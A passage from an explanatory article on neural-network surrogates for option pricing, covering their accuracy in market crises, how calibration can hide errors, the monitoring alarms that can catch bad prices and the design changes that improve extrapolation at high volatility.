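- **During the crash:** Black–Scholes became more accurate than it had been before, and comparable to the learned models overall. Both tree-based models still beat it.
- **During the recovery:** every model except gradient boosting became less accurate than in the crash.

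Gradojevic and Kukolj attribute the second result to the formula's fixed shape, which does not depend on recent data and so is less affected when the market changes. They cite earlier research that found the same in the 2008 crisis. The learned models had only a few weeks of crash prices to learn the new relationship from.

The tree-based models' top ranking also depends on the design of the test. A decision tree groups its training examples and returns a constant price for each group, so a forest's price function is flat outside its training data. Such a model can do well in a crash if it has already been trained on crash prices. If its training had stopped in January, it could not have extrapolated to higher prices as volatility rose to record levels. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which model to trust on the first day of a crash.

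Errors were largest in the recovery, which is surprising because volatility was falling. This may be partly because Gradojevic and Kukolj measured errors in dollars, and long-dated calls were most expensive in that phase. The test periods were also short, so a few unusual days could determine how the phases compare. If the data were in date order and spread evenly, the last 10% of the crash phase covers two or three days, and the last 10% of the recovery covers about six, from 8 to 15 June. The S&P 500 fell almost 6% on 11 June.

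The tests cover only calls, but their dollar errors also apply to puts. A put and a call with the same strike and maturity differ in price by an amount that does not depend on volatility, so an error in one implies an equal error in the other. The percentage error can be much larger for one than for the other. For the $100 share at 30% volatility in the earlier example, the three-month call with a strike of $80 is worth $20.40 and the put $0.40, so a 20-cent error is 1% of the call's price and 50% of the put's.

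Gradojevic and Kukolj also measured how much each input contributed to the prices. By one measure, the random forest relied most on implied volatility before the crash, but more on moneyness, open interest and maturity during it. They interpret this as a sign of panic, in which demand for options moved option prices. That would be a relationship shift, but the evidence for it is weak because the ranking was steadier across all three phases under a second measure, with moneyness and maturity at the top.

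The most accurate design in a crisis may not be the most accurate overall. Researchers compared two networks that process past market data in sequence. A transformer, the design behind large language models, was more accurate in the extreme markets of Covid-19, but an older type of recurrent network combined with an ordinary neural network was more accurate overall.

### Surrogates on crisis data

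A surrogate is trained on computed prices, which have no dates, so a date split has to apply to the choice of training range. Otherwise, a builder who has seen March 2020 can extend the range to cover it. For a fair test, the researcher sets the range using only information from before the crisis, trains the network and freezes it. On each day of the crisis, they calibrate the reference pricer to market prices and price the same options with both it and the network. This separates the network's error from the reference pricer's.

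The soybean-option surrogate in *Surface-Driven Stochastic Volatility for Commodity Options* produced prices close to Monte Carlo prices for Covid-period volatility surfaces, with substantially less computation per price. However, the paper's data, 2,998 daily summaries of the volatility surface from October 2013 to August 2025, include the Covid period. If the builders based the training range on the whole sample, the network did not have to extrapolate to price options in that period.

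Covid was also a mild test for models of soybean options. Across the entire sample, 30-day implied volatility averaged 18.60% and peaked at 39.51% on 29 June 2021, during a drought. That peak is less than half the VIX's record close, so accuracy on these surfaces doesn't show how accurate a model would be when volatility is 80%.

Even when builders use all the data, the way they draw the training inputs affects how many high-volatility examples are in the training set. The paper finds that the logarithm of soybean volatility is best described as fluctuating around a long-run level, which corresponds to a volatility of about 18.0%. The fitted process has a long-run standard deviation of 0.842 / √(2 × 6.65), or 0.23, on the log scale, where 0.842 measures the size of the shocks and 6.65 the speed of return to the long-run level. The record volatility of 39.51% is 3.4 standard deviations above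 that level. Drawing 100,000 training volatilities from this distribution would give only about 34 above the record. Drawing them evenly between chosen limits would give many more high-volatility examples.

The comparison with Monte Carlo does not measure the reference pricer's own error, which the paper gives a reason to check. The pricing model includes a parameter for how much volatility fluctuates. Daily changes in at-the-money volatility imply a different value for this parameter than the curvature of the volatility surface does. The difference could come from a premium that investors pay for protection, from jumps in the price or from approximations in the method. Whatever the cause, a simple version of the model with one constant value does not match both, and a surrogate that copied that version perfectly would have the same mismatch.

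### Real inputs without real prices

Some studies apply a network to real market data but do not compare its prices with those of traded options. Sagor, Boone and Ghanam (*Deep Learning Models for Fractional Option Pricing*, 2026) trained networks on up to 320,000 simulated sequences, each covering one trading year of 252 daily returns. The networks received only these returns and had to predict the prices of a call and a put, as well as the Hurst parameter, which measures how strongly returns tend to continue in the same direction. Every option was on a share priced at $100, with a strike of $98 and 90 days to maturity.

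On simulated test data, the better network had a root-mean-square error of about $1.30 for the call. Sagor and colleagues then applied their methods to five real return series and compared the resulting prices with one another. This comparison can show where the methods disagree, but not which is closer to the market. Sagor and colleagues state that it does not establish accuracy against traded option prices or outside the simulated conditions.

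The design would also have difficulty in a crisis because volatility was constant within each simulated year. Across the simulations, it ranged from 10% to 100%, which appears to cover even March 2020. At the start of a crisis, a real sequence might contain eleven months at 15% and one month at 80%. Its volatility over the whole year is about 27%, well inside the range, but the training data contain no year with such a change.

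Suppose the network responds only to the year's average volatility of 27%. Under ordinary Black–Scholes assumptions, with the study's interest rate of 5%, it would price the call at $7.01. If option traders expect 60% volatility over the next 90 days, the correct price is $13.32, so the network's price would be 47% too low. A test on market prices from the first weeks of a crisis would reveal this error, which a check of the year's volatility against the training range would miss.

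### Evidence on actual losses

These studies all measure pricing errors, and none identifies a bank or fund that lost money because a learned pricing model failed in a crisis. This is weak evidence that such losses are rare, because the studies use public option data rather than banks' trading records. Banks seldom disclose which model priced a contract, and the public accounts of production networks described earlier do not cover their performance in a crisis.

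Such a loss would also be hard for outsiders to recognise. Suppose a desk sells 1,000 of the three-month, 80-strike puts from the earlier example, when volatility is 80% and the share price is $100. It charges the tangent network's price of $3.35 each, but the correct price is $6.39. The share then falls to $95, which raises the correct price to $7.61. If the desk has not hedged, it has lost about $4,260, of which $3,040 comes from the network's error and $1,220 from the fall in the share price.

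The desk's accounts would show only the total loss, and in a crisis the fall in the share price is the obvious explanation. To separate the network's pricing error from the loss caused by that fall, the bank has to reprice the puts with the reference pricer as of the moment of sale. It can do this only if it has stored the network's inputs, price and version for each trade.

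## Detecting the failure while the model is in use

A bank that stores the inputs and price of every trade can find a pricing error months later. To avoid trading on the error, the bank has to notice it the same day, often with nothing to compare the price against.

### Why the error can go unseen

Errors from an extrapolating network are hard to notice because its prices look ordinary and change smoothly with the inputs, whereas many programs stop or return an absurd value when they fail. In the earlier example, when volatility rose from 30% to 80%, the tangent network's price for the 80-strike put rose from $0.40 to $3.35. The correct price was $6.39, but a trader who expected crash protection to become much more expensive would have little reason to question an eightfold rise.

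A market quote would expose this error for a listed put. But banks usually sell autocallables and barrier options directly to clients, so no exchange publishes a price for them. Hypothetical stress scenarios have no quotes either.

Quotes also become scarcer and less reliable in a crisis, as dealers widen their spreads or stop quoting some strikes. This can leave gaps in a bank's data. *Deep Learning Option Pricing with Market Implied Volatility Surfaces* builds daily surfaces from S&P 500 quotes between 2018 and 2023. It discards surfaces that allow arbitrage, which it attributes to poor end-of-day quotes, and keeps 1,051 from about 1,500 trading days. The paper does not list the missing days. A bank with a similar filter could have no market surface on the days when it most needs one.

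Daily recalibration can also hide an error.

### How recalibration hides an error

A desk calibrates a surrogate to liquid options and then uses the resulting parameters to price everything else. Calibration would produce a close match with the liquid options even if the model were wrong elsewhere, so the match is not evidence that the model works.

The tangent network shows this with a single parameter. At a volatility of 79.6%, it matches the at-the-money call's market price of $15.85 exactly, so the calibration error is zero. That volatility is almost right, but the network's price for the 80-strike put is still 48% too low.

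A model with more parameters can fit the same quotes in many ways. Cuchiero, Flonner and Kurt (2024), in *Robust Financial Calibration*, therefore describe calibration as ill-posed and bound each price using a range of plausible models instead of a single best one. They weight each option by the inverse square of its bid–ask spread, so an option with a spread four times as wide counts one-sixteenth as much. *Volatility model calibration with neural networks* (2020) similarly recommends favouring the liquid part of the surface when a model cannot fit all of it. Both choices are reasonable but leave the prices of illiquid options only loosely constrained.

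The edge of the training range can make the problem much worse. Liu and colleagues trained their Heston surrogate on starting variances v₀ and long-run variances v̄ of at most 0.5. Suppose the Heston model correctly describes a crisis market with a starting volatility of 80% (v₀ = 0.64), a long-run volatility of 20% (v̄ = 0.04) and κ = 3. Only three-month options still have reliable quotes, and they imply a volatility of 68.0%.

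1. The optimiser raises v₀ but has to stop at 0.5. With v̄ still at 0.04, the model's three-month volatility is 60.3%, which is too low.
2. The optimiser then raises v̄ to 0.372, a long-run volatility of 61%. This is three times the correct level but inside the training range. The three-month options now fit exactly.
3. The desk uses these parameters to price a forward-start call. Its strike will equal the share price in three months, and it matures nine months after that. The correct volatility for those nine months is 39.1%, but the model uses 62.9%.
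4. With a share price of $100 and an interest rate of zero, the model prices the call at $21.48. The correct price is $13.44, so the model's price is 60% too high.

These figures ignore random deviations of volatility from its expected path, so the Black–Scholes formula gives the prices.

The surrogate may match its reference pricer perfectly here, so comparing the two would not reveal the error. The warning signs are a parameter exactly at its limit and a long-run volatility that has suddenly tripled.

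If the software lets the search leave the training range, the optimiser may return wrong parameters because they offset the network's errors on the liquid options.

Rescaling can keep some inputs within the training range. *Stochastic Volatility Model with Sticky Drawdown and Drawup Processes* (2025) trained its network on a limited range of share prices and strikes, which market values often exceeded. It divided the share price, strikes and option prices by the same number, which works because the unit of currency is arbitrary, but calibration got worse as the rescaled inputs approached the edge of the range. Rescaling prices does not change volatility, so it cannot bring a volatility of 80% into a range that ends at 50%.

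Calibration can also mislead inside the training range. Brigo and colleagues tested networks that estimate rough Heston parameters from a volatility surface. The estimates were close to the true parameters, but some exotic option prices calculated from them were more than 3% wrong. This happened in about 1% of cases for forward-start and barrier options, and in almost 7% for calls on realised variance, which pay according to how much the share price fluctuates. Each simulated surface contained all 63 volatilities, whereas a crisis surface could be missing many of them. They leave missing quotes, bid–ask spreads and liquidity to future work.

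*Volatility model calibration with neural networks* recommends monitoring the calibration error regularly. This detects a model that no longer fits the liquid options, but not one whose parameters have been distorted to fit them. To detect the second kind, the desk can leave some quotes out of the calibration and compare them with the model's prices. In the example, one quote for a one-year at-the-money call would be enough, because the market price would be $18.95 and the model's price $25.19.

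### Distance from the training data

The alarm that needs the least computation compares each input with its training limits before the network runs. It catches values outside those limits, such as a volatility that is too high or an interest rate that is too low. It misses unusual combinations of values that are each within their limits, which the Mahalanobis distance described earlier can catch.

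An input's distance from the training range shows that a network is extrapolating, but not how large its error is. *Finance-Informed Operator Learning for Option Pricing with Quantum-Compatible Realizations* (2026) measures this distance as the gap between the input and the nearest training limit, divided by the width of the training range. The paper tested two models on the same 320 cases outside their training range. In most of these cases, only one input was beyond its limit, by up to 0.43 widths. Although the distances were identical for both models, the mean relative error was about 20% for one and 0.15% for the other.

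The error does not always grow with distance from the training data either. In *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025), a study of models for turbulent flow, the largest errors were not at the farthest point.

A range check can also raise a false alarm. In *Joint deep calibration of the 4-factor PDV model*, one input exceeded its upper training limit on 13 July 2016, but the network's implied volatilities stayed within the 95% confidence bands of a precise Monte Carlo simulation.

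In a crisis, a volatility alarm may go off for every option on an index, because they share the same volatility input. It would flag both the at-the-money call that the tangent network prices within 0.5% and the put that it prices 48% too low. To tell which prices are accurate, the bank needs the errors it measured for each type of contract in the controlled test.

### Static-arbitrage checks

This alarm computes the network's prices on a grid of strikes and maturities and checks whether they satisfy the call-spread, butterfly and calendar-spread conditions. It needs no market quotes or reference prices. A large violation proves that at least one of the prices is wrong, but doesn't show which one.

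Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because a complete set of prices can be free of arbitrage and still be too low. Suppose the correct volatility is 80%, but a network returns the Black–Scholes prices for 40%, which satisfy all three conditions. On a $100 share with three months to maturity, the network prices the at-the-money call at $7.97 instead of $15.85, an error of 50%, and the 80-strike put at $1.19 instead of $6.39, an error of 81%.

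Some designs pass parts of the test automatically. Van den Berg's network predicts a probability distribution, so its prices satisfy the call-spread and butterfly conditions even when that distribution is wrong. The calendar condition can still reveal an error, because the network produces a separate distribution for each maturity.

The check also needs a tolerance for small violations. An ordinary network can break a condition by a fraction of a cent even inside its training range, without any practical effect on the price.

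### Ensemble disagreement

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same examples with different random seeds. The bank prices each contract with every network in the ensemble and raises an alarm when the standard deviation of the prices is large. The alarm detects errors that vary with the seed. The two networks described earlier, which differed only in one untrained weight, gave prices $2 apart at 80% volatility, so an ensemble containing both would have raised an alarm.

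Disagreement among ensemble members does not reveal errors that they all share. Suppose five networks are trained on volatilities from 10% to 30% and continue along their tangents above 30%. Their slopes for the 80-strike put are evenly spaced from 5.77 to 6.00 per unit of volatility, close to the correct vega of 5.88 at 30% volatility. At 80% volatility, their prices range from $3.29 to $3.40, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 cents. The correct price is $3.04 above their average, or nearly 70 standard deviations. The error comes from curvature above 30% volatility, which no member's training data covered.

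Networks in an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer in other fields too. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) trained ten networks to predict how a car's bumper beam deforms. In two of the five test crashes, nine of the networks agreed almost perfectly but had the same systematic error. In one of these two crashes, the correct value was inside the ensemble's uncertainty band only 5% of the time.

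Disagreement between the networks in an ensemble can shrink as they extrapolate further. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) tested networks that model the forces between carbon atoms. As the atoms were compressed far beyond the training data, disagreement fell in every type of ensemble. One suggested explanation is that tanh units level off far from the data. Pricing networks that level off in the same way could all return nearly the same price, far below the correct one.

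Ensembles are more useful near their training data. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) studied networks that predict how a physical scene will change. For predictions one step ahead on familiar scenes, disagreement among the networks identified the worst quarter of errors with an AUROC of 0.80. Here, AUROC is the probability that the networks disagree more on a randomly chosen bad prediction than on a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Disagreement identified bad predictions less well as the networks predicted further ahead.

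Ensemble members that differ only in their seed may also be too similar. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast the next day's volatility for S&P 500 shares. They combined four network designs with three training algorithms, used 13 seeds for each combination, and tested the networks on 564,795 held-out observations.

Most combinations of network design and training algorithm had nearly the same test error. Cortesi and colleagues then trained each design with different algorithms, using the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. The forecasts differed by 5–17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the models' errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing the algorithm altered the forecasts more than repeating the training with either algorithm did. The networks also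 responded differently to large shocks in recent volatility, which matters most in a crisis.

A bank could therefore vary the training algorithm as well as the seed when it builds an ensemble. The study is only indirect evidence about option prices, because future volatility is hard to predict, so many different functions fit the data about equally well. A surrogate's training prices contain much less noise and should constrain it more tightly inside the training range. The study's forecasts were also much closer to one another than to the correct values, so disagreement does not measure the size of an error.

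### Predicted uncertainty

Some networks output an estimate of their own error along with the price. The most detailed recent example is the rough-volatility surrogate that Brigo and colleagues published in September 2026. For parameters x, it returns a predicted log price m(x) and an error size s(x). Training minimises the average of

log s(x) + (y − m(x))² / (2s(x)²)

where y is the logarithm of the simulated price. If s(x) is too small, the second term becomes large, and if it is too large, the first term does. The best value of s(x) therefore matches the typical error near x.

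Brigo and colleagues combine this estimate with the uncertainty about the model's parameters. They tested the resulting 95% price intervals on simulated cases held out of training. The table shows the median across contracts of each type, except for interval width, where it shows the median across all cases.

| Contract | Correct price inside the interval | Same, with parameter uncertainty only | Interval width, % of price |
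|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-start call | 97.2% | 94.6% | 0.65% |
| Barrier put | 95.8% | 78.8% | 2.20% |
| Call on realised variance | 96.9% | 94.2% | 1.66% |

The network's estimate of its own error matters most for barrier options. Intervals that leave it out miss the correct price of a typical barrier contract in about a fifth of cases. The intervals were wider for the types of contract with larger pricing errors, so their width would be useful in an alarm.

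Brigo and colleagues drew their test cases from the same ranges as the training data, with volatilities up to 50%. They did not test the intervals at higher volatilities, set an alarm threshold or measure how many bad prices such a threshold would catch.

At 80% volatility, the predicted error s(x) is itself an extrapolation. Suppose it halves from 2% of the price at 40% volatility to 1% at 50%, and the network continues this trend. At 80%, the predicted error would be about 0.1%, so it would be smallest where the network has no training data. With a different trend at the edge of the training range, s(x) could just as easily trigger an alarm for every price.

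*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) compared three ways to estimate uncertainty in networks that replace engineering simulations. One was an ensemble, and another was dropout, which runs a single network several times with random parts of it weakened or switched off and measures how much the results vary. Neither method compares new inputs with the training data.

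Their third method replaces the network's last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty usually grows with distance from the training examples. But the Gaussian process measures distance after the earlier layers have transformed the inputs. If these layers give a crisis market nearly the same internal values as a calm one, the uncertainty stays low.

A bank can scale up uncertainty estimates that prove too small on test data, but the scaling factor may not remain valid in a crisis. Conformal prediction, which builds intervals that contain the true value at a guaranteed rate, has the same limitation. Tangsali and colleagues note that the guarantee requires new cases to come from the same distribution as those used to set the intervals.

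### Autoencoder reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then approximately rebuilds the input from them. If it was trained on ordinary volatility surfaces, a large difference between a new surface and the rebuilt version suggests that the new surface is unusual. This check doesn't require option prices from the surrogate, but it requires a fairly complete market surface.

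The autoencoder in *Deep Learning Option Pricing with Market Implied Volatility Surfaces* compresses 820 volatilities into ten numbers, which a second network uses to price options. The paper shows the autoencoder's reconstruction of the volatilities for 10 March 2020, six days before the VIX's record close. The errors were slightly larger than on two ordinary days, but the researchers describe the result as quite accurate.

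A small reconstruction error on such a day is good for pricing but discouraging for an alarm, which would have to be triggered by a large error. The paper does not state whether that day was in the training set. If the researchers split the 1,051 surfaces at random, there was an 80% chance that it was. They did not test the reconstruction error as an alarm.

Bouman and Heskes (2025) give a more general reason for doubt in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*. They prove that linear autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct points arbitrarily far from the training data, and they found similar failures in experiments with ReLU networks.

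Suppose a linear autoencoder compresses one-month and one-year volatility into one number. In its training data the two volatilities are always nearly equal, so it learns to replace both with their average.

| One-month volatility | One-year volatility | Rebuilt as | Error in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 18% | 20%, 20% | 2 points |
| 30% | 10% | 20%, 20% | 10 points |
| 80% | 80% | 80%, 80% | 0 |

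The alarm detects the unusual combination in the second row, which a simple range check might miss, but it gives the most extreme market in the table a perfect score.

In the S&P 500 data used for the pricing autoencoder, the main pattern of variation was a nearly parallel shift of the whole volatility surface. An autoencoder that has learned this pattern may be able to reconstruct a surface on which every volatility has doubled. A bank can test this by doubling the volatilities on surfaces from calm markets and checking whether the reconstruction error rises.

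The conditions under which autoencoder alarms are reliable remain poorly understood, according to *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026).

### Spot checks against the reference pricer

A spot check reprices a sample of contracts with the reference pricer. It is the only one of the six alarms that measures the network's own error, F(x) − R(x), directly. If a fraction p of valuations is bad, the chance that n random checks include at least one of them is

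1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of valuations are bad, 300 random checks give a 95.1% chance of finding at least one. For the same chance, the bank needs 29 checks if 10% are bad and about 3,000 if 0.1% are bad. If each check requires a ten-second simulation, 300 checks take 50 minutes on one processor or 30 seconds on 100.

Finding no bad price in 300 random checks suggests that fewer than 1% of valuations are bad, but those few may involve the bank's largest positions. The bank can use fewer checks if it knows where errors are likely. Suppose 1% of valuations are bad and all of them are low-strike puts, which make up 5% of the portfolio. One in five of these puts is then bad, so 14 random checks within the group give a 95% chance of finding one. A sensible sample therefore includes randomly chosen contracts, large positions, and types of contract that did badly in the controlled test.

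The checks should also use the parameters the desk is currently trading on. *Pricing and calibration in the 4-factor path-dependent volatility model* (2024) does this for a network that approximates the VIX within a volatility model. After each calibration to VIX data, the researchers compared the network's implied volatilities for VIX options with those from a slower simulation. This tests the network on that day's inputs, but it does not detect distorted parameters, because both methods use the same ones.

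Simulation noise can make a correct price look wrong. If the bank flags every difference of more than two standard errors, 300 checks of a perfectly accurate network will produce about 14 false alarms. At three standard errors, they will produce about one. The standard error depends on the contract. Brigo and colleagues used 500,000 paths in their simulations, and in 99% of cases the standard error was below 0.5% of the price for forward-start options and below about 2% for barrier options.

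For a market-trained network, the bank can only run spot checks against market quotes, which are least available when the check is most needed.

### False alarms and the order of checks

How much a bank should trust an alarm depends on how common bad prices are. Suppose an alarm flags 80% of bad prices and 10% of good ones, and the model produces 10,000 prices. If 1% of them are bad, as might happen in a calm market, the alarm flags 80 bad prices and 990 good ones, so only 7% of its warnings are right. If 30% are bad in a crisis, it flags 2,400 bad prices and 700 good ones, and 77% of its warnings are right.

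Using more checks also produces more false alarms. If six independent alarms each go off wrongly on 1% of days, there will be at least one false alarm on about 15 trading days a year. After investigating many false alarms, staff may raise the thresholds or stop responding, which makes the alarms less useful when a crisis comes.

The next table applies the alarms to two earlier examples: the 80-strike put that the tangent network priced 48% too low, and the forward-start call priced 60% too high after calibration.

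| Alarm | Put, with volatility outside the range | Forward-start call, with bent parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data | caught | caught only if the bank flags parameters at their limits |
| Static arbitrage | caught, because the tangent prices break the butterfly condition | missed |
| Ensemble disagreement | missed if members share the slope | probably missed |
| Predicted uncertainty | unknown | missed unless it includes parameter uncertainty |
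| Autoencoder error | may be missed if all volatilities rise together | unreliable with few quotes |
| Spot check | caught if the put is in the sample | missed if both pricers use the same parameters |

The bank should run the range check first, before every valuation. It takes almost no time and catches both errors if the bank also flags parameters at their limits. After each calibration, the desk should look for sudden changes in the parameters and compare the model's prices with quotes left out of the calibration. Arbitrage checks are also quick and can run at the same time. Spot checks are slower, so the bank should begin with large positions and contracts flagged by the faster checks, then add a random sample to find errors those checks miss.

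Ensembles, predicted uncertainty and autoencoders should come later, because their scores may not rise when the error does. Tangsali and colleagues advise testing such scores on deliberately shifted cases before relying on them. They divide the growth in uncertainty by the growth in error. If uncertainty doubles while the error grows tenfold, the ratio is 0.2, and the score greatly understates the growth in error. The bank can calculate this ratio for a surrogate from the controlled test, where it knows the correct prices at 80% volatility.

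## Building a model that stays accurate in high volatility

An alarm can flag a doubtful price but does not provide a better one. The builder of a surrogate can make bad prices rarer by changing the network's training data, inputs, behaviour at extreme values or output form. These changes reduce only the network's own error, F(x) − R(x).

| Remedy | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wider training range | Nothing, but the network can interpolate at the added inputs | More reference prices, and possibly a worse fit in calm markets |
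| Rescaled inputs | The same price for contracts that the pricing model treats as equivalent | Only works if the pricing model has such equivalents |
| Known limits built in | The limiting price at extreme inputs | The builder must know the limit and where it becomes accurate |
| Predicted distribution | No call-spread or butterfly arbitrage | Only covers payoffs that depend on the price at one date |
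| Penalties for arbitrage | Nothing, but violations become rarer | Some loss of accuracy in some tests |

### Wider training ranges and stress samples

The most direct remedy is to run the reference pricer on crisis inputs before a crisis and add the results to the training data. A network trained on volatilities up to 100% only has to interpolate at 80%. Antonov, in *How can our knowledge of asymptotics translate into control*, argues that this is not fully satisfactory. Nobody knows in advance which input values the network will have to handle, covering a wide range takes many more training examples, and the network may fit moderate inputs less well because it must also fit extreme ones.

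The number of training examples needed depends on how many input ranges the builder widens. The rough Bergomi network of Horvath and colleagues took eight forward variances as inputs, each with a maximum of 0.16 (40% volatility). Raising all eight maximums to 0.64 (80% volatility) would make each range 4.2 times as wide, so the builder would need 4.2⁸, or about 97,000, times as many examples to keep them equally dense.

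Networks usually need far fewer examples than this, because prices change smoothly between them. Van den Berg trained a network with six model parameters and maturity as inputs, and most of the gain in accuracy came from the first 10,000 or so parameter combinations. A builder can only find the right number by adding examples until the test error stops falling.

Most of the computing time goes into the reference prices. Sester and Xu spent a day or more simulating their examples but only 22 to 82 minutes training each network. Simulations at high volatility are also noisier. For a three-month at-the-money call, getting the same sampling error in dollars takes about 23 times as many paths at 80% volatility as at 20%, though getting the same percentage error takes only about 1.5 times as many.

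A small typical error across a wide range of volatilities can also hide poor accuracy in calm markets. The Black–Scholes surrogate of Liu and colleagues covered volatilities from 1% to 100% with a typical error of 0.009% of the strike, or 0.7 cents for an option with a strike of $80. If the error is about the same throughout the range, it is 0.1% of the price of the three-month put from the earlier examples at 80% volatility, but 18% at 20% volatility, where the put costs only 4 cents. Brigo and colleagues reduce this problem by training on the logarithm of the price, so that training minimizes percentage errors instead of dollar errors.

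Builders therefore look for a compromise when choosing training ranges. *Learning the Exact SABR Model* (2025) covers SABR, a model with random volatility that banks use for interest-rate options. Its parameter ranges are meant to suit different market conditions without including unrealistic values. The training data contain about 1.57 million volatility surfaces, two-thirds of them for short maturities, where the data are noisier. But builders have to decide which values are unrealistic before the next crisis, and few would have included negative oil prices before April 2020.

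Stress sampling adds chosen crisis conditions to the training data without covering the whole wider range. Horvath and colleagues draw the eight forward variances independently, so all eight are almost never high at once. If the builder instead draws one common level for all eight in 10% of the 68,000 examples, about 1,360 examples will have all eight in the top fifth of the range.

These examples all have flat term structures, but short-dated volatility usually rises most in a crisis. The builder can sample short-dated and long-dated volatility separately and connect them with a curve, which gives rising, flat and falling term structures from two random numbers. In Baradel's hedging test, including occasional volatility jumps in training reduced accuracy only slightly in calm conditions, which suggests that a modest share of stress samples can be enough.

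Stress samples still cover only the crises the builder has thought of. With 20 inputs that can each be high or low, there are more than a million combinations of extremes. Basing the samples on past crises reduces the number of combinations, but the inputs then move together only as they did in those crises. In March 2020 interest rates fell as volatility rose, so samples based on that month would not prepare a network for an inflation crisis in which both rise.

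### Inputs that bring a crisis into range

Some crisis options have the same price as calm-market options already in the training data. If the network's inputs capture this equivalence, it can price those crisis options by interpolation, without any new examples.

With an interest rate of zero, the Black–Scholes formula for a call can be written as

C/K = m·N(d₁) − N(d₂)

d₁ = ln(m)/v + v/2, d₂ = d₁ − v

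where m = S/K is moneyness and v = σ√T is total volatility. A three-month option at 80% volatility therefore has the same price as a two-year option at 28.3%, because 0.8 × √0.25 and 0.283 × √2 both equal 0.4. On a $100 share, both at-the-money calls cost $15.85 and both 80-strike puts cost $6.39.

A network trained on volatilities of 10% to 30% and maturities of up to two years has to extrapolate to price the three-month option at 80% if it takes σ and T as separate inputs. If it takes v instead, it can interpolate, because the option's v is 0.4 and the training data run up to 0.3 × √2, or 0.424. This would remove the 48% error that the tangent network made on the put, provided that the training data also cover that strike.

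The benefit depends on maturity:

| Maturity | Highest volatility in range, separate inputs | Highest volatility in range, total volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 30% | 147% |
| 3 months | 30% | 85% |
| 6 months | 30% | 60% |
| 1 year | 30% | 42% |
| 2 years | 30% | 30% |

The change doesn't help with the longest options, because no low-volatility option in the training data has an equally high total volatility. The three-month option at 80% volatility has a total volatility of 0.4, which is also close to the edge of the training data. If the builder draws volatility and maturity evenly from their ranges, only about 0.5% of the examples have a total volatility above 0.4. Drawing total volatility evenly instead gives the network more examples above that level.

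The interest rate does not need to be a separate input either. The builder can replace the share price with the forward price, F = S·e^(rT), and multiply the network's output by the discount factor e^(−rT). The network then needs only F/K and v. This removes limits such as the 2% minimum rate in the training data of Liu and colleagues. It also reduces the number of training examples needed, since a grid with 50 values per input has 6.25 million points for four inputs but 2,500 for two.

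Other pricing models have similar equivalences, but they are harder to use. In the Heston model, a three-month option has the same price as a two-year option if the starting variance, the long-run variance, the speed of mean reversion (κ) and the volatility of variance are all divided by eight. A three-month option in a crisis with a starting volatility of 80%, a long-run volatility of 20% and κ = 3 therefore corresponds to a two-year option with a starting volatility of 28.3%, a long-run volatility of 7.1% and κ = 0.375. The network can interpolate only if its training data include such a low long-run volatility and such slow mean reversion.

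Contracts with the same total volatility may not be equivalent if they have fixed dates. For example, a two-year autocallable with quarterly checks has eight chances to end early, while a three-month one has only one.

### Known limits at extreme inputs

Mathematicians can often work out what an option's price approaches as an input becomes very large or small, even when they need a simulation to calculate the prices in between. This limiting behaviour is called an asymptote. With an interest rate of zero, a call's value approaches zero when the share price is far below the strike, and the share price minus the strike when it is far above. As volatility grows without limit, the call's value approaches the share price.

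Antonov and colleagues build these limits into the model:

1. They construct a spline, a smooth curve or surface made of polynomial pieces, that has the correct limits at extreme inputs.
2. They subtract the spline from the reference prices, which leaves a remainder that approaches zero at the extremes.
3. They train a network on the remainder. Its special layer adds up bell-shaped curves and forces the total to zero beyond a chosen distance.
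4. The model's price is the spline plus the network's output.

Far outside the chosen region, the spline alone determines the price. Vladimir Piterbarg, one of the method's inventors, notes in NatWest's *Something Old, Something New* that banks also have to explain their prices. A known limit is much easier to explain than a network's output.

Antonov and colleagues demonstrated the method on SABR, for which they could calculate the correct values for any parameters. *Setting boundaries for neural networks* describes the demonstration but gives no error figures. It also reports that Numerix planned to use the method but had not yet added it to its production library.

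Routray and Hientzsch (2024), in *Enforcing asymptotic behavior with DNNs for approximation and regression in finance*, tested a simpler version at the bank Wells Fargo. Between a lower edge L and an upper edge U, their price is

F(x) = A(x) + G(x)·z(x)

where A carries the limits, G is an ordinary network and z is a polynomial proportional to (x − L)²(x − U)². Because z and its slope are zero at both edges, the price joins the limit smoothly. Outside the edges, the price is A(x) alone.

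The Black–Scholes test used the share price as its only input. The call had a strike of 10, a volatility of 10% and one year to maturity, and the edges were at share prices of 7 and 13. The training set had 50,000 examples with share prices from 0 to 20. The plots show that the built-in limits made the fit more accurate and training faster. In an earlier test on an artificial function, fixing the limits in advance worked better than learning them together with the network.

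This is evidence that the model fits better, but not that it extrapolates better, because the training data extended well beyond both edges. Volatility was also constant, and where the edges should be depends on it. At 10% volatility and a share price of 13, the limit S − K gives 3.00, and the correct price is only 0.0015 higher. At 80% volatility the correct price is 5.25, so a model with the same edges would give a price 43% too low. The upper edge would have to be at a share price of about 170 for the limit to be as accurate as it was at 10% volatility.

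The limit for very high volatility is even further away. A three-month at-the-money call reaches 99% of the share price only at a volatility of about 1,030%. At 80%, it is worth only 16% of the share price. The limit therefore prevents absurd prices at enormous volatilities, but the price at 80% depends on training data or on how the spline fills the gap. A bank that wants accurate crisis prices from this method still has to include crisis volatilities in its training data.

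A network can also learn its asymptotes from data. *Differential Machine Learning* (2020) treats a straight line with an unknown slope as a reasonable asymptote for pricing functions, and activation functions such as softplus guarantee that the network has one. In the paper's test on a Bachelier call with 8,192 examples, the network extrapolated much better than a polynomial over a deliberately unreasonable range. Linear extrapolation makes sense in the share price because a call's value approaches a straight line. But it can still be inaccurate for low-strike puts as volatility rises, as the tangent network showed.

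### Alternatives to neural networks

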